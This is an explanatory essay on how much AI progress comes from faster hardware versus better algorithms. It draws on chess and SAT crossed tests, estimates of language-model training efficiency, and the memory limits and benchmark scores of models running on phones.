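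Moravec's account shows that falling prices do not automatically give each program more computation. He also claims that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware researchers use. This claim is harder to establish, because his examples, such as chess and image analysis, are problems where processing speed was an obvious limit. Many researchers avoided such problems for that reason and worked on ones where they thought the limit was the program's knowledge. A faster computer might have helped them much less.

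Slow machines also influenced which ideas researchers pursued. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec complained that computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human abilities such as sight and hearing, and that this was distorting research. According to LeCun, most neural networks from the 1950s to the 1980s used neurons whose output was either on or off, largely because this avoided multiplication, which was very slow at the time. Backpropagation needs neurons whose output changes smoothly, and LeCun thinks this is one reason it did not catch on until the late 1980s, when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions a second.

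Speed alone did not make convolutional networks popular with researchers, however. In the 1990s LeCun's group at Bell Labs had ANNA, a chip that could run a convolutional network about 500 times faster than the best workstations, with similar accuracy on zip codes. It came close to commercial use, but the company chose software on ordinary signal-processing chips instead. By the late 1990s the group's networks were reading 10 to 20 per cent of all bank cheques in the United States, but most machine learning researchers had lost interest in the method.

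LeCun blames the decline on scarce data and software as well as slow computers. Large labelled data sets existed for only a few tasks, and he and Léon Bottou had to write their own network-building program, which was not freely available until 2002. The method worked well on problems that suited the machines and data of the time, but researchers could reasonably doubt that it would work on bigger problems.

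### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton draws a general rule from this sort of history: general methods that can use more computing power overtake methods hand-built around what people know about a problem. Most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in such knowledge the obvious way to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

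Suppose that building expert knowledge into a program makes it as good as a general program with ten times the computation. If the computation a given sum buys doubles every two years, the general program catches up in less than seven years, even if nobody improves it, provided the expert program gains nothing from the new hardware. If the expert program gained just as much, it would keep its lead indefinitely. Sutton's argument therefore depends on his claim that built-in knowledge eventually stops helping, or even gets in the way, while search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

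In its strongest form, Sutton's lesson is that researchers should prefer algorithms that keep improving with more computation, so the choice of algorithm still matters. He adds that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover that complexity itself. The 2010 digit experiment is good evidence for his view, because a plain network with enough computation matched more elaborate methods.

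The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. People no longer wrote rules for recognising a cat, but they designed convolutional networks to treat a cat the same way wherever it appeared in a picture. He also criticised the systems' energy use and need for enormous data sets, and doubted that Moore's law would continue to supply cheap computation.

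Brooks is right about convolution. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that convolutional networks need far fewer weights because they make strong and mostly correct assumptions about images. The plain network of 2010 had no convolution, but it still relied on someone's knowledge of how handwriting varies. Karpathy's failed transformer also supports Brooks's view, because transformers assume less about images than convolutional networks do. Built-in knowledge seems to be most useful when computation is scarce. Brooks and Sutton could both accept that, but they disagree about how long computation stays scarce. Cheaper chips account for less than half of the recent growth in training compute, so Sutton's lesson now depends on growing budgets as well as on Moore's law.

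In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, an introduction to a reprint of Sutton's essay, DeLong (2025) agrees that scale combined with general methods keeps winning, but questions how wide a range of problems this holds for. Success at chess, speech and images does not show where the range ends.

Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* argues that an idea can win because it suits the available machines, so its success does not prove that it was the best idea. An idea that fails today may only lack a suitable machine, as neural networks did for decades. Hooker worries that such failures are becoming harder to correct, because companies are building more chips specially for today's neural networks and researchers who want to try something different fall further behind in speed. Sutton's advice to choose methods that improve with more computation could therefore favour those that improve with more of the current kind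 of chip.

The history of GPUs supports her emphasis on luck. Researchers reported a nearly twentyfold speedup for a neural network on a GPU in 2004, according to Dean, but until 2007 programmers had to write such calculations as a series of drawing operations. Nvidia removed that requirement with CUDA, a system for running general programs on its chips. According to Understanding AI, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, intended it for scientific work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks. Investors disliked the project, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent by the end of 2008. Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech-recognition network in 2009.

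## What newer algorithms gain on the same machines

A chess program from 2016 could have matched the world champion while running on a desktop computer from 1994. IBM used a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. Newer algorithms have brought comparable reductions in the computing power needed for logic and planning problems. They have also greatly reduced the computing power needed to train neural networks, although estimates of the reduction range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

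Researchers separate the effects of algorithms and hardware with a crossed test, running an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine. Karpathy's modernised digit reader, for example, is a new program that would have run on the 1989 workstation.

### Chess on a 1994 desktop

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how well a modern chess program would play on old computers. He used Stockfish 8, which searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with hand-written rules. A slower machine examines fewer positions in the same time, so he simulated the old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine.

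He had Stockfish play 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. The results gave each speed a rating on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent. He then used published benchmarks to convert the speeds into MIPS and matched these to the years when machines that fast went on sale.

On a 2019 computer running at about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell below 3,000 at a few thousand MIPS and to 2,850, Garry Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. Intel's 486DX4, a desktop processor from 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997 when he was champion, had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special chess chips.

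Hippke also compared Stockfish with the best desktop programs of each year. Where the gap was widest, those programs needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as Stockfish to reach the same rating, which put them slightly more than ten years behind. These figures are consistent if computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months. The gap shrinks on very slow machines, such as the 386 computers of the 1980s, because no algorithm can do much with so few operations. Hippke expects future chess programs to gain less than three orders of magnitude on a 486.

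His conversions are rough, with an error of perhaps 20 per cent in compute and up to two years in the dates, but this hardly matters for a gap of a hundredfold or more. A more serious objection is that he slowed the program down without reducing its memory, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. Other people's results, which he cited in 2021, suggest the effect is small. Stockfish normally uses 128 MB to store positions it has already examined, which was possible but uncommon on a 486, and changing that amount moves its rating by only a few points.

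The result also depends on the type of program. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, would have a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish reaches that level with half the compute. A larger network might not fit in an old computer's memory, and any network has to be trained first. One commenter on a later chess experiment pointed out that KataGo, a neural-network program for the board game Go, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older Go programs can't reach that level even on large computer clusters, but nobody could have trained KataGo's network on the machines of twenty years earlier.

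Pocket Fritz, a chess program for mobile devices, played at grandmaster level on a phone in 2009. By then, chess at that level no longer required a large machine with specialized chips. But because both the program and the processor were newer than Deep Blue's, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from faster hardware.

### Old chess programs on new machines

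New programs may owe part of their lead to being written for bigger computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed measuring this with two matches. In one, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to win.

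In a hypothetical example from Christiano, the new program can win on the old hardware with 1 per cent of the compute, but on modern hardware the old program needs 10,000 times as much compute as the new one. The new program is then 100 times as efficient at the task the old one was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 arises because it is better suited to large machines. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment.

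In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tested Rebel 6, an old program from a series that had won the 1992 computer championship. It lost all 1,000 of its games against a current version of Stockfish, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. He therefore compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only eight times as fast in those eight years.

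Giving the 2013 version eight times as much compute raised its rating by 189 points. The full gap between the versions was 379 points in an independent rating list and 631 in the developers' own tests, which exaggerate differences because the versions mostly play each other. Hippke attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the progress to hardware and the rest to algorithms. All his games lasted 30 seconds or less, though he expects longer games to give similar results.

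The value of extra hardware also depends on how much hardware a program already has. Another experiment measured this for Houdini 3, a strong chess program from 2013, by playing two copies against each other and letting one examine twice as many positions.

| Positions examined per move | Rating points gained |
|---|---|
| 4,000 instead of 2,000 | 303 |
| 32,000 instead of 16,000 | 208 |
| 256,000 instead of 128,000 | 136 |
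| 2 million instead of 1 million | 93 |
| 4 million instead of 2 million | 79 |

Stockfish 8 also gains less from each doubling of computing speed as hardware gets faster. In Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), halving its thinking time from 90 to 45 seconds a game lowered its rating by only 14 points. According to speeds Hippke collected, Stockfish examined about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989 and 71 million on a desktop processor from 2021. That is 16 doublings in 32 years, and the later ones added far less to its strength than the early ones.

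Because of these diminishing returns, whether hardware or algorithms have contributed more depends on the standard of play. According to Hippke's curves, a program with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's computing more than a thousandfold, so hardware has contributed more at the 1995 standard. But no affordable amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the level of 2015, so algorithms have contributed more at that later standard.

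### Logic problems on a 1999 computer

For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran both old and new SAT solvers on new computers and on real old ones. SAT (satisfiability) is the problem of finding out whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because 50 variables have more than a quadrillion combinations.

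The old machine was a Pentium III computer from 1999, and the new one was a server with Intel Xeon processors from 2019. Each of six SAT solvers attempted 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem.

| Program | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
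| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new programs solved 94 problems on the old computer, and the old programs solved 80 on the new one. If we count a problem as solved when at least one of the three programs in a group solved it, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

The new programs solved an average of 97 more problems on the 2019 computer than on the 1999 one, compared with 27 more for the old programs. MapleSat19 was the best program on the 2019 computer but the worst of the three new ones on the 1999 computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily to modern hardware, which is the effect Christiano was asking about.

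They also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote old and new SAT methods in a uniform style. His version of an early search method solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one, so it gained nothing from two decades of hardware progress. Adding a step that simplifies each problem before the search did not help on the old computer, where the program solved four problems, but on the new one it raised the number solved from four to 45.

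The problem set may have favoured the new programs, because developers had often used it for tuning. But each program could use only 512 MB of memory, which removed one of the new server's advantages. Doubling the limit made very little difference in the cases checked.

### Production planning and other problems

The most dramatic figure for algorithmic progress still comes from the 2010 report by the US President's science advisers, which credited algorithms with making production planning 43,000 times faster and hardware with making it about 1,000 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61 per cent of the combined 43-million-fold gain and hardware for 39 per cent, a much more even split than the raw factors suggest.

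The 43,000-fold gain comes from one benchmark problem, but a larger set shows that it was not an outlier. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reanalysed 1,892 planning problems of a related type, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a total gain of nearly 700,000-fold. Hardware improved about 1,500-fold over the same period. The benchmark's designer heads a company that sells such software, so he had an interest in showing rapid progress. However, he stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, which understated the gain by making the early programs look faster than they were.

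Other comparisons show smaller gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of planning software from about 2001 to 2020. Algorithms made ordinary planning problems 9 times faster to solve and problems with whole numbers 50 times faster, while hardware made both about 20 times faster. The paper also cites a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million items, 30 to 43 per cent of the families improved faster than hardware, but many barely improved at all.

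Katja Grace's review of chess, Go, planning, SAT and physics simulation, which Hernandez and Brown quote, found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware. She warned that this was probably optimistic, because people tend to measure progress where there has been a lot of it. The improvements mostly came in small steps and followed a fairly smooth curve.

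### Training a network with less computation

Neural networks need a different test, because most of the computation goes into training rather than use. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy, which in their version meant including the right label in its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of photographs. They trained a series of published networks and counted the compute each used to reach that level.

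By 2019 the best network, Google's EfficientNet-b0, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's training compute. It made 1/22 as many passes through the images, with half as many operations in each pass. A 44-fold gain in seven years is a doubling every 16 months, while Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain in the same time.

This saving would cut training on the CM-5 from three months to about two days, if the newer network ran as efficiently on the machine's processors. But Hernandez and Brown credit the saving partly to architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs. A researcher in 1993 would have needed to start with the finished design, because the search would have taken far too much compute.

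The factor of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been only 30-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* raises a more general problem with the choice of target. Early networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms seem less important, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. Christiano's two chess matches have the same problem.

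### Rates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to avoid depending on a single target by fitting one formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how badly each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their starting point was a known relationship between this error *L*, the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

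*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants. The formula says that bigger models and more data both help, with diminishing returns. To include better algorithms, they let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

effective *N* = *N* × e^(*gt*) and effective *D* = *D* × e^(*ht*)

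where *t* is the time in years. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so effective compute grows at the combined rate *g* + *h* even if the real machine stays the same. The fitted rate was 0.99 a year, which doubles effective compute every 8.4 months and multiplies it by 2.7 every year. The likely range for the doubling time was about 5 to 14 months. The growth in actual compute still contributed more to the models' improvement than better algorithms did.

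This method assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute on a small model as on a large one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of size could change over time, and these fitted almost as well, so their data can't rule out savings that grow with scale.

By late 2025, researchers could use tests of what models can do instead of prediction error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It gave every model a capability score and every test a difficulty score, set so that a model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. This puts models on a common scale even if they never took the same test.

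They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much additional compute helps, and *b* measures how good the algorithms are. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The average *k* across three such families was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with compute alone would require e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute each year, so they conclude that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same capability about sixfold a year.

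The result is very uncertain, because *k* appears in an exponent and each family had only four models. Meta's second family gives a rate of 4 times a year, and its third gives 20. If compute helps less, the method attributes more of the same overall progress to algorithms. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no saving to a 50-fold saving.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives higher estimates still. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently. The slope implies that the compute needed to catch up, meaning to reach a level of ability that other models have already reached, fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

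MIRI's estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues leave out. It also covers the arrival of reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. By one estimate, that change was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Spread over two years, it alone would add a factor of about three a year. This is real progress, but part of it comes from shifting computation from training to use.

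Other influences probably push the figure too high. Developers may tune newer models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Some models also learn from the output of larger ones, whose training compute is not counted in the smaller models' totals. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes such models from its estimate of the effect of algorithms.

Some recent estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of roughly three to four times a year. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because one is the result of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is inferred from the prices of AI models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

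### Savings that grow with the machine

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind the progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had measured, which comes to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one newer component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

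Most components saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate savings, including the transformer design's, gave a factor of 21.7. Testing all the improvements together gave only 7.9, because they partly did the same job. Adding published estimates for inventions outside these tests brought the total to less than 100, far short of 22,000.

They found most of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. Before transformers, the standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. As compute increased, an LSTM's error fell more slowly than a transformer's. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to get down to a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

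The advantage grows with training compute because the new design's error falls faster as compute increases. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to *F*^(−*p*) for the old design and *F*^(−*q*) for the new one, where *F* is training compute and *q* is larger than *p*. To match the new design at compute *F*, the old one needs compute proportional to *F*^(*q*/*p*), so the saving, measured as the ratio of the two amounts, grows as *F*^(*q*/*p* − 1). If *q* is 20 per cent larger than *p*, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving about four times as large.

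Extending the measured trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training size for 2023, gave a 352-fold saving in compute from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. A better balance between model size and training data, adopted after a 2022 study, saved another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements saved a factor of 2.6. The combined saving is about 3,360-fold, equivalent to 2.1-fold per year.

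This total relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiment had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the fitted trends start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 level. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well, and the same effort might have made LSTMs perform better.

Estimates for small machines don't require this extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by only about a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. The CM-5 could have done 10¹⁶ FLOP in about two days. Its owners would have gained something from the language-model methods of 2023, but far less than 22,000-fold.

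| Estimate | Standard that the models must reach | Period | Saving in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | A given error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | A given error in predicting text | About a decade | 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | A given error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
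| Ho, Denain and colleagues | A given score across many tests | Up to 2025 | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | An ability that earlier models already had | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

After three years, algorithms that improve 2.7-fold a year cut the compute needed for a task by a factor of about 20. At 6-fold a year the factor is 216, and at 60-fold it is 216,000. A forecast therefore depends mostly on which rate the forecaster picks.

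The measured gain also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of their weights for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs of the same period grows by about 63 per cent a year, even without any new invention, because the models keep getting bigger, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

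It isn't clear that better algorithms account for most of these savings. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design and in training text since 2019. On what they call a naive reading, better collection and filtering of text explains most of the progress in that period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name. Yet a large comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The rates in the table combine the effects of better algorithms and better data, and the size of each is still disputed.

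### Dividing the credit

Even testing every combination of old and new hardware and software leaves a choice about how to divide the improvement between them. In the SAT experiment, the old programs solved 26.3 per cent of the problems on the old computer and 40.0 per cent on the new one. The new programs solved 46.8 per cent on the old computer and 95.5 per cent on the new one. Together, the new hardware and software raised the success rate by 69.2 percentage points.

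If the hardware improves first, it raises the rate from 26.3 to 40.0 per cent, and the new software then raises it to 95.5. If the software improves first, it raises the rate to 46.8 per cent, and the new hardware then raises it to 95.5.

| Order | Points credited to hardware | Points credited to software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 13.7 | 55.5 | 20% |
| Software first | 48.7 | 20.5 | 70% |
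| Average of the two | 31.2 | 38.0 | 45% |

The same four measurements are consistent with hardware accounting for a fifth of the gain or for most of it. Hardware alone adds 13.7 points and software alone adds 20.5. The other 35 points, about half the gain, appear only when both improve, so they can be credited to either one. Hippke's split for Stockfish raises the same issue, because he gave the old version faster hardware first, which credits any joint gain to software.

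The average in the last row is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a group's joint result. According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, an earlier study applied this method to image recognition and gave algorithms 25 to 70 per cent of the credit, compute 30 to 55 per cent and data 10 to 30 per cent. The method treats the causes evenly, but it does not describe what would have happened if one had been missing. Without new hardware, the SAT programs would have gained 20.5 points, not 38.

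Statistical studies of past progress also have trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithms, because both improved at the same time. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, and that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in compute. But if programmers improved their methods every year as computers became faster, those percentages may include some of the gains from better methods.

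The bigger difficulty is that hardware helps people find the algorithms. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that people misread crossed tests for this reason. If compute had stayed at its old price, researchers would never have done the trial and error that produced most of the clever methods that now run so well on old machines. They might have worked instead on small hand-made improvements with no lasting value. The SAT test runs the new programs on the old computer without counting the two decades of faster machines their developers had to test them on.

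This argument is strongest for neural networks. If a saving appears only in large models, nobody could have discovered it by training small ones, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some methods that look bad at small scale would work well at large scale. The argument is weaker for simple methods that people could have worked out on paper, such as AlexNet's neurons, although even these needed testing. A slower supply of hardware would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress too, but a crossed test can't show by how much, because it starts with algorithms that have already been invented.

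## What modern AI can run on a phone

A phone from 2025 can run a language model with 3 billion parameters at about 30 tokens a second. Recent models of roughly that size outscore the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a hard science test. But a phone would need centuries to train even a small language model from scratch.

### Memory limits both size and speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor uses nearly every parameter. A phone's fast caches are far too small to hold the whole model, so the processor has to read the parameters from main memory again for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) turns this into a simple upper limit:

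tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in bytes

A parameter stored in 4 bits takes up half a byte, so 3 billion of them fill 1.5 GB. A phone that reads memory at 60 GB/s can read them all 40 times a second. Generating each token requires reading all of them once, so the phone can write at most 40 tokens a second.

In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this formula. On a Xiaomi 15, a phone from 2024, main memory delivered 57 to 60 GB/s to the main processor. The table compares the resulting limits, calculated from each model's rounded parameter count, with the speeds they measured on that processor.

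| Model | Size at 4 bits | Limit at 60 GB/s (tokens a second) | Measured (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.5 GB | 120 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75 GB | 80 | 54 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.5 GB | 40 | 27 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 1.9 GB | 32 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5 GB | 17 | 13 |

Two phones from 2025 ran the 3-billion-parameter model slightly faster, at about 30 tokens a second. The formula leaves out several sources of delay, including the time the model takes to read its stored data on earlier tokens for each new token, which grows with the length of the text. Larger chips can fall much further short of the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, used only 27 per cent of its bandwidth when serving a single user, mainly because the computer controlling it could not issue instructions fast enough.

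Faster arithmetic would hardly speed up text generation. At 2 FLOP per parameter, generating 27 tokens a second takes about 160 GFLOP/s, while the same phone's graphics chip peaks at 4,230 GFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The phone's neural processor has an even higher theoretical speed, but it usually generates text more slowly than the main processor because it gets only about 40 GB/s from memory. Each time a data centre reads a parameter from memory, it can use it for many users' requests, but a phone normally has one user and so, as *MNN-AECS* (2025) points out, has no other requests to combine.

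The extra arithmetic helps a phone read a prompt, because the phone can process all the prompt's tokens together. In Google's *Gemma 4* figures, an iPhone 17 Pro reads 2,878 tokens a second with the small E2B model but writes only 56. Reading the model's entire 2.58 GB file for each written token would take 144 GB/s, which seems too fast for the phone, so it is probably reading only part of the file. For example, the model needs only one row per token from the table that turns tokens into numbers.

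Memory also limits the size of the model. *Lever* (2026) puts a typical phone's working memory at around 10 GB, which the model has to share with the operating system and other apps. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) found that an iPhone 17 Pro with 12 GB shut down their app when it used more than about 6 GB. At 4 bits each, 12 billion parameters would fill that 6 GB by themselves.

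### Making models smaller

The simplest way to shrink a model is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 different values. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, those values can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3. Each group has its own scale, so an unusually large weight reduces precision only within its group. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to about a quarter and raises the speed limit fourfold.

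Developers can reduce the damage by imitating the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Apple (2025) used this method to store its 3-billion-parameter phone model at 2 bits per parameter, or about 0.75 GB. Rounding the intermediate results as well is riskier. Cai and colleagues found that one such method more than doubled the speed of two Llama models. Across five models, though, versions with rounded intermediate results had 10 to 42 per cent higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the best ordinary 4-bit versions.

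Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can provide much more information than ordinary text. After the words "She poured the", a page of text contains only the word that came next, while a large model can give a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 40 per cent for "tea" and 15 per cent for "milk". According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple's 2026 models were distilled from Google's Gemini models. Someone must train the large model before it can be used this way.

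A third approach is to use only part of a large model at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This reduces the data read and the arithmetic done per token, but the phone still has to store the unused experts. Flash storage has enough room for them, but *Lever* puts its speed at only about 5 GB/s. Loading 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each from flash for every token would limit a phone to 2.5 tokens a second.

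Apple gets around this in AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full model stays in flash, and the phone loads a set of experts for the whole prompt, changing them only occasionally as it generates the response. *Paging the Experts* (2026) shows that an iPhone can also run a more conventional mixture-of-experts model from flash by keeping some experts in memory for reuse. The experiment used a single phone and did not test whether the model gave better answers than a smaller one that fits in memory.

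### How small models score

Google DeepMind publishes scores for several sizes of Gemma 4, its 2026 family of models. The E2B and E4B versions are for phones and other small devices. The 31B version would need about 15.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, too much for almost any phone.

| Test | What it measures | E2B | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 60.0% | 69.4% | 85.2% |
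| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 43.4% | 58.6% | 84.3% |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 37.5% | 42.5% | 89.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 44.0% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| τ²-bench, average of three areas | Using software tools to complete tasks | 24.5% | 42.2% | 76.9% |

According to a table by Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and scored 31 per cent on GPQA Diamond in June 2023. Storing that many parameters would take 900 GB even at 4 bits each. Less than three years later, E2B scores higher on the same test and fits on a phone.

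Alibaba's Qwen team reports 79.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro for a model with 4 billion parameters and 82.5 per cent for one with 9 billion. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in May 2024, scored 74 per cent in Epoch AI's table. The smaller Qwen model would take up about 2 GB on a phone and the larger about 4.5 GB, which is close to the iPhone's limit for one app.

Scores fall quickly at smaller sizes. Qwen reports GPQA scores of 51.6 per cent for its 2-billion-parameter model and 11.9 per cent for its 0.8-billion-parameter model. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The smaller model probably scores below that because it often fails to finish its reasoning or give a valid answer.

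Many of the higher scores come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes much longer on a phone than in a data centre. At 30 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take five and a half minutes, and longer once the phone gets hot.

Apple has not published standard benchmark scores for its 2026 models. In its own side-by-side comparisons of text answers, human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model on 45.6 per cent of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 23.3 per cent. The new model is therefore better at the same size, but these comparisons do not show how it performs against other companies' models.

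### How far phones trail the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the best models that can run on a single high-end gaming GPU match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It estimates that open models of any size, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, lag the frontier by 5 to 22 months, depending partly on the test.

Phones are further behind the frontier than desktop graphics cards, because a card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has several times as much memory. Comparing the April 2026 scores of two Gemma 4 models, E4B and E2B, with Epoch AI's table of older models gives a rough estimate of the gap. On GPQA Diamond, E4B beats a leading model from June 2024 but not one from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, it falls just short of the best model of February 2024. E2B's GPQA score is close to that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023. Both models are therefore roughly two years behind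 the frontier, although Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model does better on MMLU-Pro.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly small models catch up. They define a model's density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective number is how many parameters a model in a standard reference series would need to get the same score. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among 29 open models tested on five benchmarks, the highest density followed this formula:

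ln *ρ* = *At* + *B*

Here *ρ* is the highest density so far, *t* is the time in days and *A* is about 0.007. Dividing ln 2 by 0.007 gives a doubling time of 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched a 7-billion-parameter model from September 2023.

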